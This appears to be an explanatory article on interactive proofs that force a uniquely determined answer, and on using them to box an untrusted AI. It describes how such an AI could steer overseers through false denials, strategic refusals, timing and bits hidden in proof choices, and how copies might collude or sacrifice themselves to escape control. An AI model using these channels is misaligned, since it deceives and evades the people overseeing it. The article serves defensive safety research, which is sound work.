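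For d variables and d limits, the verifier multiplies the matrix by x and its transpose by y, then compares the results. This takes about d² arithmetic operations, roughly as many as reading the matrix. Finding an optimum takes about d^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps). When the protocol appeared, the best known value of ω was about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. For d = 10,000, the verifier needs about 10^8 operations, and finding an optimum now takes about 10^9 instead of 3 × 10^9, ignoring constants.

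This comparison counts every arithmetic operation as one step, although the numbers are very long. With a thousand variables and a thousand limits, L is at least 2,000, so ε^1000 has at least six million binary places. A verifier doing exact arithmetic on such numbers could lose its whole speed advantage. It can avoid them by keeping ε as a symbol and comparing expressions such as 1 + ε and 1 + ε² term by term. Each price then has up to d + 1 terms, and checking the dual constraints means checking a product of two large matrices. The prover can send that product, and the verifier can test it in about d² steps by multiplying both sides by a random vector, with a small chance of error.

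### 3-SUM: counting the false matches

The three-list problem is called 3-SUM. Take the lists (1, 6, 10), (2, 5, 9) and (−12, −15, −7). Three triples sum to zero: 6 + 9 − 15, 10 + 2 − 12 and 10 + 5 − 15. The canonical answer is the triple that comes first by position, with the first list counting most, so it is 6 + 9 − 15.

Following the usual recipe for a lexicographically first answer, the prover sends this triple and proves that three kinds of earlier solution do not exist:

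- one that uses a number before 6 in the first list;
- one that uses 6 and a number before 9 in the second list;
- one that uses 6, 9 and a number before −15 in the third list.

The verifier could check the claims about 6 without help, by sorting the lists and scanning them. The claim about the numbers before 6 takes more work to check, because it can involve nearly all n³ triples.

The proof of that claim uses remainders. If three numbers sum to zero, their sum is a multiple of every prime p. Other triples may also have a sum that is a multiple of p, and these are false matches. The prover looks for a prime with few false matches, then sends the prime and a list of all of them. The verifier does the following:

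1. It counts how many triples have a sum that is a multiple of p, without going through the triples.
2. It checks that the prover's list contains exactly that many triples, all different.
3. It checks that every sum on the list is a multiple of p and is not zero.

If these checks pass, the list contains every triple whose sum is a multiple of p. Any triple that sums to zero would be on the list, but none of the listed sums is zero, so no such triple exists.

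In the example, only 1 comes before 6, which leaves nine triples. With p = 5 there is one false match, 1 + 9 − 15 = −5. (With p = 3 there would be five.) To count the matches, the verifier turns each list into a polynomial whose exponents are the remainders modulo 5. The number 1 becomes z, the second list becomes 1 + z² + z⁴, and the third becomes 1 + 2z³. Their product is

z + z³ + 2z⁴ + z⁵ + 2z⁶ + 2z⁸.

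Each coefficient is the number of triples whose remainders add up to its exponent. The only exponent divisible by 5 is 5, and its coefficient is 1, which matches the prover's list. The fast Fourier transform multiplies such polynomials in about p log p steps, however many triples there are.

Now suppose the prover sends 10 + 2 − 12 instead. It has to show that no solution uses 1 or 6, but 6 + 9 − 15 is a solution that uses 6. Its sum is zero, which is a multiple of every prime, so the verifier's count always includes it. The prover cannot list a triple whose sum is zero, so its list is one entry short whichever prime it picks.

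A good prime always exists. A non-zero sum of O(log n)-bit numbers has only O(log n) prime factors, so the n³ triples cause at most about n³ log n false matches over all primes. That is an average of at most about n^1.5 log n per prime over the first n^1.5 primes. At least half of those primes have no more than twice the average, so the prover needs only a few random tries to find one, and testing each prime takes about n² steps. Smaller primes would make the verifier's counting faster but the list longer. Counting and going through the list take about the same time when the primes are near n^1.5.

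A program can also use this idea without a prover. *3SUM in Preprocessed Universes* describes an algorithm that computes the false matches for three large sets once, in about n² steps. Given any subsets of those sets, it can then use the list of false matches to check for a solution in about n^1.5 steps.

The proof is long because the list can contain billions of triples for a million numbers. *Improved Space Bounds for Subset Sum* (2024) reports a proof by Akmal and colleagues that no solution exists. If the verifier can use randomness, the proof's length and checking time are both nearly linear in n. Using this proof for the claim about the first list would make the whole canonical check nearly linear. But that proof's setting allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it doesn't by itself give a doubly efficient protocol.

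Goemans and colleagues also claim the same times for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, but this doesn't follow from the 3-SUM protocol. The known reduction turns 3-SUM into the point problem, and applying the protocol to points would require a reduction in the other direction.

### Triangles whose weights cancel

In the zero-weight triangle problem, every edge of a graph has a weight, and a valid answer is a triangle whose edge weights sum to zero. The prime method works here too, using matrix multiplication to count matches. With a prime near P, counting takes about P·n^ω steps and leaves about n³/P false matches. The two are equal when P = n^((3−ω)/2), for a total of about n^((3+ω)/2), or n^2.625 for ω = 9/4. Goemans and colleagues use a weaker bound of n^(2+ω/3), which is now n^2.75.

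The prover needs this proof only to show that no zero-weight triangle has an earlier first vertex. Once the first vertex is fixed, the verifier can try all pairs for the other two vertices in about n² steps.

### Hitting sets and orthogonal vectors

In the hitting set problem, the input is two collections of sets, and a valid answer is a set from the first collection that shares an element with every set in the second. Let the first collection be {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 3} and {5, 6}, and the second {2, 5} and {3, 6}. Both {2, 3} and {5, 6} are valid, and {2, 3} is canonical because it comes first. For each earlier set, the prover names a set in the second collection that it misses: {3, 6} for {1, 2}, and {2, 5} for {3, 4}. To get the verifier to accept {5, 6}, a prover would have to name a set that {2, 3} misses, and there is none. The verifier's work is proportional to m, the total size of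 all the sets, while a brute-force search takes about m² steps.

The prover can refute each candidate by naming one set that shares no element with it, because the question has the form "is there a set such that for every other set there is a common element?" Goemans and colleagues extend this to graph properties written with k quantifiers, each a "there is" or a "for every" about a vertex. For a graph with m edges, the verifier takes about m^(k−2) steps and the prover m^(k−1). The exception is a formula whose quantifiers are all "there is" except for a final "for every".

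The orthogonal vectors problem has that form. The input is n strings of d bits, and a valid answer is a pair of strings that never both have a 1 in the same position. With the strings 111, 110, 011, 001 and 100, three pairs are valid: 110 with 001, 011 with 100, and 001 with 100. The canonical pair is 110 with 001, so the prover has to show that 111 has no partner. If the verifier can't flip coins, nobody knows how to prove such claims much faster than by comparing all the pairs.

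The protocol counts partners using a method by Ryan Williams. For two strings u and v, the product of (1 − uᵢvᵢ) over all positions i is 1 if they are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. Summing this product over all strings u gives the number of partners of v. The protocol then replaces each bit vᵢ with a polynomial in x that equals the i-th bit of the j-th string at x = j. The result is a polynomial R(x) whose value at x = j is the number of partners of the j-th string. In the example, R takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 at the points 1 to 5.

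The prover sends the coefficients of R. The verifier computes R directly at one random point, which takes about nd steps, and checks that the prover's polynomial has the same value there. If the prover sent a different polynomial, it agrees with R at fewer than nd points. For a million strings of 100 bits and arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^61, a wrong polynomial passes with probability below one in 20 billion. As in the sumcheck protocol, the prover must send its polynomial before it sees the random point.

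The verifier can then compute all n partner counts from the coefficients in about nd steps. It checks that every string before the first one in the answer has no partners, then compares the answer's first string directly with the candidates for second place. A prover that sent 011 with 100 would have to send a false polynomial, with R(2) equal to 0 instead of 1.

A similar count works for finding k vertices of a graph that are all joined to one another, but it saves time only when k is large enough. For k = 6, the verifier takes about n^5 steps, while an algorithm based on matrix multiplication finds such vertices in about n^4.5. For k = 9, the verifier takes about n^6 steps and the algorithm about n^6.75.

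The table leaves out logarithmic factors and uses ω = 9/4. The last column gives the time to find any valid answer with algorithms known in late 2026.

| Problem | Verifier | Prover | Finding any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, d variables and limits | d² | d^2.25 | d^2.25 |
| 3-SUM, n numbers per list | n^1.5 | n² | n^1.92 |
| Hitting set, total size m | m | m² | m² |
| Orthogonal vectors, n strings of d bits | nd | n²d² | n²d |
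| Zero-weight triangle, n vertices | n^2.75 | n³ | n^2.9945 |

Goemans and colleagues leave open whether a prover in a doubly efficient proof ever has to do much more work than it takes to find the canonical answer.

### The faster algorithms of October 2026

Goemans and colleagues chose 3-SUM and zero-weight triangle partly because most researchers believed that no algorithm could solve them much faster than the textbook ones, which take n² and n³ steps respectively. The belief about triangles rested on a similar one about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points of a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved these beliefs in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, giving deterministic algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3-SUM, n^2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths and n^2.9983 for zero-weight triangle. Anthropic's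 AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

The central algorithm multiplies an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, where D is much smaller than N, but has to compute only a prescribed set of N²/√D of the product's N² entries. It follows a known recursive method for the full product but skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. If D is at most N^(1/18), this takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write down the full product. Researchers had long known how to turn 3-SUM and all-pairs shortest paths into this task, but had used the connection as evidence that the task was hard.

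*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler algorithm for 3-SUM that avoids matrices and runs in time n^1.965. It uses the fact that adding two binary numbers produces no carries if they never have a 1 in the same position, as in 1010 + 0101 = 1111. The positions of the 1s in the sum are then the union of the positions in the two numbers, so the search for a sum becomes a search for two non-overlapping sets with a given union. Inclusion-exclusion over subsets can count such pairs. The algorithm handles the small subsets once for all the targets and only the large ones separately for each target. Most pairs of numbers have a 1 in the same position, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random and repeats the search until any real solution is likely to show up without carries.

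Other papers soon lowered the exponents further. *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) reached 2.9964 for shortest paths, and *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) reached 2.9945 for both shortest paths and zero-weight triangles. For 3-SUM, *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (2026) uses a deterministic program with exponent 1.9203.

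The verifiers are still much faster than the best search algorithms. For a million numbers, n² is 10^12. An exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1% of that and an exponent of 1.9203 about two thirds, ignoring constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous for their own algorithms. The 3-SUM verifier needs about 10^9 steps. The margin is smaller for zero-weight triangles, where the verifier takes about 10^11 steps on 10,000 vertices and the best search takes about 9.5 × 10^11.

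None of the proofs assumed that the problems were hard, so their guarantees are unchanged. The prover's n² steps for 3-SUM are now slightly more than the best known time for finding a solution, but the definition allows the prover any fixed power of that time.

The new algorithms also give a canonical answer without a prover. A program can find the earliest usable number in the first list by testing whether any solution uses the first half, then repeatedly halving the range. This takes about 20 tests for a million numbers. Sorting and scanning the other two lists completes the first triple. A user who can run about n^1.92 steps therefore needs no help, so a prover is useful only to someone who can run n^1.5 steps but not many more.

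The new method does not speed up orthogonal vectors. The main reason to think that problem hard was a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, which is now false as well. But the known translation turns satisfiability into orthogonal vectors and not the reverse, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability does not give one for orthogonal vectors.

### An authority that chooses everyone's parameters

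Goemans and colleagues describe a case where the prover has a clear motive to take advantage of being able to choose the answer. Many cryptographic systems need public parameters that all users share, such as a prime p and a generator g modulo p. A central authority with more computing power can choose and announce them. Users can check that p is prime and that g is a generator, but the authority may have picked a pair with a hidden weakness that only it knows how to exploit.

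Suppose one valid pair in a million has such a weakness. An authority that is free to choose finds a weak pair after about a million tries. If it has to prove that its pair is the canonical one, it can use only one pair, which it didn't select and which has a one-in-a-million chance of being weak.

Joshua Fried, Pierrick Gaudry, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé showed in 2016 that such a weakness can be exploited in practice. They built a 1,024-bit prime that looked random but had a hidden structure. Knowing the structure, they needed about two months on an academic computer cluster to solve the mathematical problem that protects users' keys.

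The best-known case of distrust is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict the generator's output. No outsider could tell whether the designers had done so. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013, after press reports about leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, and removed it from its recommendations in 2014.

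Once everyone agrees on p, a simple protocol gives a canonical generator, although Goemans and colleagues do not give one for primes and generators. The authority sends the prime factors of p − 1, and the verifier tests 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a generator. A number g is a generator if, for every prime factor q of p − 1, the power g^((p−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p. For p = 7, the prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3. The canonical generator is 3, because 2 fails (2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1) and 3 passes both tests. For most large primes, the search ends after a few candidates.

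Agreeing on p is harder. In practice, an upward search finds the smallest 1,024-bit prime, but that prime would be a poor choice. It is 2^1023 plus a relatively small number, and the attack on the 2016 prime exploits this kind of structure. Some internet standards instead build their primes around the binary digits of π and add the smallest number that gives a prime with the required properties, so that anyone can repeat the search.

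## Asking an untrusted AI for an answer fixed in advance

An AI that solves problems its users can't solve is much like an authority that chooses everyone's cryptographic parameters, in that its answer can be valid and still serve some other purpose. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a year before Gat and Goldwasser's paper, Paul Christiano separated safe questions from risky ones. If a problem has a unique answer that a program can verify, people can ask a dangerous AI for it and look only at an answer that passes. If the problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide.

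The post mainly proposes confining the AI with cryptography. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result, without the key and without learning anything about the data. If the AI runs in encrypted form, nobody without the key can detect any effect of its work on the outside world. A trusted program checks the AI's output while it is still encrypted. The key holder first decrypts only the one-bit result of the check, then decrypts the output only if it passed.

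*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that such encryption takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary computing, too much for any practical use in the foreseeable future. But the filter doesn't depend on the encryption, because any box that isolates the AI needs a rule for what may leave it.

### Spelling out an answer in yes/no questions

Christiano tried three such rules in a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). Letting out every valid answer is dangerous, because a correct proof can also contain a threat or a trick. Letting out only one bit, which tells the user whether the AI found an answer, leaves the AI almost no influence but doesn't give the user the answer. Under the third rule, the user asks many one-bit questions, each to a fresh copy of the AI, and uses the replies to spell out the shortest answer, or the first in dictionary order if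 several are equally short.

Suppose the valid answers are 1011, 1101 and 01101, and the user allows at most eight bits. Halving the range of lengths and then fixing one bit at a time takes seven questions:

| Is there a valid answer … | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| of at most 4 bits? | yes |
| of at most 2 bits? | no |
| of at most 3 bits? | no |
| of 4 bits that begins with 0? | no |
| of 4 bits that begins with 10? | yes |
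| of 4 bits that begins with 100? | no |
| of 4 bits that begins with 1010? | no |

The result is 1011. The AI can't fake a "yes", because it has to give the filter an answer of the kind described, but it can fake a "no" by failing to give one. An AI that prefers 1101 can therefore reply correctly to the first four questions and then deny that any answer begins with 10. The search then moves on to answers that begin with 11 and ends at 1101. If the AI also denies that there is an answer of at most four bits, it can lead the search to 01101. False denials thus let the AI choose any of the three answers again.

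Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this. Each copy would care most about avoiding destruction, and the user would destroy every copy that failed to produce an answer. Commenters objected that the copies, without communicating, might predict one another's reasoning and all sacrifice themselves for a common goal. Christiano first called this the sticking point of the argument, then added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

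The post also describes a faster search that takes about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long, while the simple method needs about two per bit. The search uses around 40 questions to find the proof's length by repeated halving. It uses another 40 or so to find how many random conditions leave exactly one proof, much as in Valiant and Vazirani's method, and the filter then lets that proof through whole. Which proof survives depends on the coin flips, as in that method.

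### Asking for the shortest proof

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. One of the contest's two oracle designs has to pick its answer from a short list, which limits its influence to a few bits.

One entry in the comments proposed giving a mathematical problem to several oracles and releasing the proof only if they all returned the same one. This has the same weakness as asking one prover twice. Another commenter pointed out that lying oracles might also agree, if the same lie benefits each of them most. That commenter also expected that proofs only a very capable AI can find would often be long and full of arbitrary decisions, each of which could carry a few bits of information.

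The remedy proposed in the discussion was to ask the oracle for only the shortest proof. The oracle would also have to prove to a simple checking program that no shorter proof exists. This second proof would have to stay hidden from people because it contains arbitrary decisions of its own. Another commenter suggested requiring the second proof to be the shortest of its kind as well, but that would require a third proof, and so on without end.

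The proposal left two problems. Several proofs may tie for shortest, as 1011 and 1101 do above. The second proof may be far too long to write down, since nobody knows of short written proofs of nonexistence for NP-complete problems.

### The protocol

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), a forum post from August 2022, solves both problems on paper. It breaks ties by dictionary order and replaces the written proof with an interactive one. The AI is the prover, and a small program that people have written and inspected is the verifier. The question names its own answer: "from the set of the shortest certificates, output the lexicographically first one". With the sumcheck protocol for the proofs of nonexistence, an exchange runs like this:

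1. People write a program that checks certificates, set a maximum length, and load both into the verifier.
2. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can send messages only to the verifier.
3. The verifier asks the same kind of questions as in the search above. To support a "yes", the AI sends a certificate that fits the description, which the verifier checks and then deletes.
4. To support a "no", the AI has to prove that the number of such certificates is zero.
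5. If any proof fails, the verifier outputs ⊥ and keeps back everything it has found so far. Otherwise it outputs the certificate at which the search ended, and nothing else leaves the box.

In the example, five of the seven correct replies are "no". For the output to be 1101, the AI would have to prove that no valid four-bit answer begins with 10, which is false because 1011 is valid.

The search isn't necessary. The AI can send 1011 at the start and prove four claims: that no valid answer has fewer than four bits, and that no valid four-bit answer begins with 0, 100 or 1010. This is the usual way to prove that an answer is lexicographically first, with one added claim about length.

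### Proof checkers and bits of choice

AI systems in 2026 write many proofs for programs such as Lean, which check every logical step. These programs can confirm that a theorem is true, but they accept any valid proof of it. If a proof consists of a hundred lemmas that don't depend on one another, the AI can put them in any of 100! orders. Its choice of order can encode about 525 bits, enough for a 65-character message. Its choice of names and comments can encode more.

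A program could delete a proof's comments, rename everything by a fixed scheme and sort the lemmas, but it couldn't turn one line of argument into another. *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (UC Santa Barbara, 2026) reports that two teams working with AI found separate proofs of the same result.

Here is what the AI can choose under three rules, counting its option to send nothing acceptable:

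| What leaves the box | Possible outcomes | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid proof, with 100 lemmas in any order | 100! proofs, or nothing | 525 |
| Only the news that the AI found a proof | the news, or nothing | 1 |
| The first of the shortest proofs | that proof, or nothing | 1 |

In each of the last two rows, the AI controls only one bit, by choosing whether to cooperate or refuse. But under the third rule the user gets a complete proof, perhaps millions of bits long. The question determines every bit of it, so the AI can't use the proof to send a message.

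### What the AI would have to compute

For several questions, such a protocol would be practical. Their canonical proofs ask little more of the prover than the ability to find an answer:

| Canonical answer | Messages | What the prover has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest prime factor of a number | one | factor the number |
| Lexicographically greatest optimum of a linear program | one | solve the program and its dual |
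| First three numbers that sum to zero | one | compare about n² pairs |
| First isomorphism between two graphs | a constant number | solve graph isomorphism |
| First of the shortest proofs of a theorem | at least one per bit of the proof | count the valid proofs among up to 2^n candidates |

The last row, which the forum posts are about, is the hardest. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete. A satisfying assignment for a formula gives a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, and an unsatisfiable formula has no such proof if the proof system is sound. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no constant-round protocol can fix a single proof for each provable statement, whatever rule picks the proof.

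With many rounds, the verifier's work is easy. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists the prover's work as an open problem, noting only that the known theorem lets the prover use polynomial memory, which "is not much of an upper limit" on its time. In the sumcheck protocol, the first message alone is a sum over all candidates. A computer that tests 10^18 candidates a second gets through all 60-bit strings in just over a second and all 85-bit strings in a little over a year, and every further bit doubles the time. Cleverer counting methods might handle somewhat longer strings, but 85 bits is only about ten characters of text, and a proof of an interesting theorem runs to thousands or millions of bits.

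An AI can therefore be extremely good at finding proofs and still be unable to show that the proof it found is canonical. One good idea can be enough to find a proof, but showing that it is canonical requires ruling out every shorter proof, including those nobody would think of.

The user can avoid this difficulty by fixing a search program instead of a property of the answer. They write a deterministic program that looks for a proof within, say, 10^15 steps, and ask the AI to run it and prove what the program returned. Known proof systems for delegated computation are efficient for both the user and the AI if the search can test its candidates in parallel. The answer is canonical because it depends only on the question and the program. But the AI supplies only computing power, so the answer is no better than what the program can find.

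The program could contain a trained AI model with fixed settings, which would also fix the output for each question. But if that model is the untrusted AI, its training has already determined which answer it gives, so a proof that it gave that answer is no reassurance.

### Leaving the choice to coins

A user who doesn't need the same answer every time can use random bits to choose one. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Simon Fischer, 2024) adds a random condition to the question. The user draws a random hash function that maps each possible answer to one of m values, and accepts only valid answers that it maps to 0. Any fixed answer meets this condition with probability 1/m.

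Suppose a question has 2^100 valid answers, of which 2^40 would serve some hidden purpose of the AI. With m = 2^70, the chance that any of these harmful answers meets the condition is at most 2^40/2^70, or about one in a billion. About 2^30 valid answers meet it, and the chance that none does is negligible. The AI still has 30 bits of choice, but almost certainly only among harmless answers. With m = 2^97, about eight answers remain, which leaves the AI three bits of choice, but the chance that no answer remains is then up to one in eight.

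The verifier needs no proof of nonexistence, because it only checks that an answer is valid and has the right hash value. But the search takes more work. An AI that can only generate valid answers and try them one by one needs about 2^70 (10^21) attempts. The user also has to estimate how many valid answers there are before choosing m, and Fischer leaves open how to do that. Lowering m after a refusal is risky, because the AI may have refused in order to get m lowered.

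A commenter in the 2019 contest had suggested a more abstract version. The AI would prove to a checker that it gives each answer with at most c times the probability that a default random choice would. With c = 1, the AI's only choice is whether to answer, and each doubling of c adds at most one bit. But the AI would need to know the whole set of valid answers, which again takes far more than finding one.

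All of these methods assume that harmful answers are rare. Christiano had already warned that the methods don't help if almost every cure for cancer that meets the user's conditions would also wipe out humanity. In a more ordinary example from a comment under Fischer's post, an AI planning a large medical research project has to choose between two suitable database programs, one of which has a history of insecure default settings. One bit of choice is enough for the AI to pick the insecure program every time, and outsiders then break in and copy the AI. A canonical rule or a coin flip would take that bit away, but either could still select the insecure program by accident.

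### When the judge is a person

All the protocols so far need a program that checks answers, but many tasks that people give to AI systems don't have one. Researchers who study AI models as provers mostly work on this problem. Their methods check that an answer is right but don't fix which right answer the prover gives.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) use the example of a long legal contract in which a human expert would have to judge every passage. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that the verifier can only query. Interactive proofs such as sumcheck fail here because they need a formula for the check, and human judgment doesn't have one. They therefore add a second AI that argues against the first. The two AIs narrow their disagreement to a single step of the reasoning, which a person then judges.

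If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest model needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the contract is. But two contracts can both be sound, and the first model still chooses which one to defend. Debate can also fail to check correctness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subquestions so hard that its opponent can't locate the flaw, even though both know there is one.

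Debate also requires two evenly matched models, one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) needs only a single prover when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share ε of the human judgments changes. In one of the paper's protocols, the prover commits to a full record of the questions and judgments by sending a short hash. The prover then proves that the record leads to the claimed result, and the verifier asks a person randomly chosen questions from the record.

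If more than 1% of the judgments in the record are false, 459 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. If at most 1% are false, they don't change the result, because it is robust. The same 459 checks are enough for a record of ten thousand judgments or ten million. This version is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

Another version is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the prover's freedom of choice causes a problem within the proof itself. When later questions depend on earlier judgments, many slightly false records of those judgments can pass the checks, and a cheating prover could pick whichever one led to the later questions it wanted. Chen, Kalai and Xi fix this by having the prover send checksums of the record at the start. The checksums commit the prover to essentially one record for a given contract, but they don't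 affect which contract it submits.

Other projects train models to give proofs. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to convince a fixed verification algorithm that its output is correct. The model succeeds on most inputs, while the algorithm is sound on every input and against any model. This fixes the answer only if the question has just one correct answer. Even then, there may be many proofs. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 can only be 6, but a proof can consist of any two integers a and b such that 12a + 18b = 6, and infinitely many pairs work, including a = 2, b = −1 and a = −1, b = 1. Because the model can choose among these proofs, the user should see only the answer. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also train the verifier, so any guarantee depends on what the verifier has learned.

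A canonical answer is much harder to get from one prover when a person is the judge. Suppose the rule is to take the first acceptable draft of a contract from a fixed list, and the AI claims that a million earlier drafts are all unacceptable. Checking this claim is like detecting a single 1 among a million bits. The AI's messages don't help, because it can send the same ones even if one of the drafts is acceptable. The verifier therefore has to ask the person about at least a third of those drafts. The protocols for robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* don't help either, because a single judgment can change which draft is the first acceptable one.

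Two competing AI systems do much better. The first names a draft, and the second wins if it can name an earlier one that is also acceptable. The person reads at most two drafts, however long the list is. Li's algorithm for Range Avoidance uses its two competing provers in a similar way. The result is guaranteed to be canonical only if the second AI finds and names an earlier acceptable draft whenever there is one. If the two AI systems cooperate, they can pass off any acceptable draft as the first acceptable one.

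## What an untrusted prover can still choose

An AI that must prove its answer is canonical can still choose whether the user gets that answer, because it can always make the verifier reject. Each question therefore has two possible outcomes, s(x) and ⊥, whereas k allowed answers would give k + 1. This gives the AI one bit of choice per question, and the bits add up because most users ask more than one question. The AI may also influence users through the timing of the output, the messages in the proof, the verifier's rare errors and the wording of the question.

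### Refusals that steer the next question

Over twenty questions, the AI can produce any of 2^20 patterns of answers and rejections, so it has 20 bits of choice. The user can't tell which rejections were deliberate, because an honest AI that fails to solve a problem also produces ⊥.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, the forum post that proposed the oracle protocol, calls this problem "potentially fatal" because refusals change people's plans. Suppose a team asks for one type of machine design, and plans to ask for a second type if that request fails and a third if the second fails too. An AI that refuses twice gets the third type built. Each design is the canonical answer to its own question, but the AI has picked which of the three the team receives.

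One remedy is for the team to write down all its questions before the first session and ask every one, regardless of the answers. The prover can then leave gaps by refusing to answer, but it can't change which questions are asked. The plan may also branch, so that the next question depends on earlier results. But then the team has to be content with every possible ending, and a plan with twenty branching steps can have a million endings. The team may also know too little at the start to write a plan that reaches its goal.

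The rule for releasing answers matters as well:

| Rule for twenty fixed questions | Possible outcomes | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Release every answer that passes | 2^20 | 20 |
| Stop at the first rejection | 21 | 4.4 |
| Release all twenty answers or none | 2 | 1 |

The last rule leaves the AI the least choice, but if the AI truly cannot answer one question, the user loses the other nineteen answers.

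The verifier also has to reject without giving a reason. In the search that spelled out 1011, the AI had to support seven replies in turn. If the verifier reported which reply had failed, the AI could choose among eight outcomes, a failure at any one of the seven replies or the full answer, and so convey three bits.

The other remedy uses the fact that people decide which AI to run. They can modify or stop using an AI they suspect of withholding answers. They can also give several AIs problems of different estimated difficulty and look for one that fails where it should succeed. This only works if people can judge difficulty reliably, which is why *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* doesn't treat it as completely safe.

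A commenter under *How to safely use an optimizer* doubted that replacement would work. New AIs might cooperate with the ones people had scrapped, each refusing because it expected whichever AI got free to reward the rest. Simon Fischer, who wrote the post, replied that this would take nearly perfect coordination. Each AI would have to predict, for every kind of question, whether people had already found the answer with another AI's help, because otherwise its refusal would expose it. But he allowed that if some class of problems stands out naturally, all sufficiently capable AIs might refuse that class without communicating.

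The same commenter asked whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less" and answered "Maybe". At one bit per question, an AI would need about 8,000 questions to send a kilobyte through refusals. Fischer thought the danger could be considerably worse than that if people let the AI use refusals to trick them into asking more or different questions.

### The moment of the answer

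An AI that may finish at any second within an hour can choose among 3,600 finishing times, and that choice can carry 11.8 bits. Over twenty questions that adds up to 236 bits, far more than it can send by choosing whether to refuse.

The remedy is for the verifier to set a fixed deadline, count any late answer as a refusal, and release every output, including ⊥, at a fixed time after the deadline. With a one-hour deadline, the user waits the full hour even for a problem that took the AI a second. If the deadline is too short, the AI will miss it on problems it could have solved. Extending the deadline after a refusal gives the AI another choice, so any extension must be planned from the start.

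This only controls when the verifier's output appears. A computer also draws power, produces heat and may have flaws that let a program break out, and no theorem about proofs covers those. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* therefore leaves it to the designers of the box to guarantee that refusal and timing are the only loopholes.

### The messages behind the answer

Canonical soundness fixes the verifier's output but not the prover's messages. Goldwasser and colleagues note that they neither assume nor guarantee that only one prover strategy succeeds. In their isomorphism protocol, the verifier outputs 1324 whichever of the eight isomorphisms the prover sends. Anyone who reads the exchange can see which one the prover sent, which gives them three bits that the output doesn't contain. The prover's choice of generators gives them further bits.

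The simple remedy is for the verifier to delete the prover's messages and pass on only its own output. It also has to delete the logs of rejected sessions. Engineers will want to read those logs most, to find out what went wrong, and a dishonest prover can cause a rejection whenever it wants people to read its messages.

The proof can't be deleted when outsiders have to check it themselves, for example when an authority publishes cryptographic parameters for everyone. The messages then have to be unique too. The unambiguous proofs of Berger and colleagues achieve this for interactive exchanges, but a record of such an exchange convinces only the party that flipped the coins. A published proof usually has to be a single message that anyone can check.

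Cryptographers encountered this problem in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, by Lepinski, Micali and shelat, describes an auctioneer who sells a series of similar prints. Bidders submit encrypted bids, and the auctioneer proves who won each round without revealing the amounts. A zero-knowledge proof has to contain random choices, so the same result has many valid proofs. A dishonest auctioneer can generate proofs until the first 20 bits of one match the winning bid, which takes about a million tries. An accomplice among the bidders can then read the amount from the proof and use it in the next round, while everyone else sees an ordinary proof.

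Requiring the auctioneer to derive all random choices from one secret seed doesn't help, because nobody could check that it did. Lepinski and colleagues instead add a set-up phase before anyone knows what statements will need proof. The prover publishes a key, and from then on each statement has only one acceptable proof for each certificate the prover knows. During the set-up, each verifier sends the prover a sealed envelope, so that accomplices can't learn the prover's secret key.

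The method works only for statements that have a single certificate. Graph colouring with three colours, where neighbours must have different colours, doesn't qualify, because swapping the colours turns any valid colouring into five others. The prover can therefore choose among at least six proofs, which gives it about 2.6 bits of choice. The proof for the smallest prime factor does qualify if the verifier requires the prime factors in sorted order, because a number has only one prime factorization.

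In *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues replaced the envelopes with one published message from each party. They require that if a dishonest sender is given a random bit after the set-up, no accomplice can guess it noticeably better than chance, unless an observer would reject the exchange. Their protocol achieves this as long as at least one party was honest during the set-up. They show that no protocol can achieve it if both were dishonest, except for statements that an efficient algorithm can decide without a proof.

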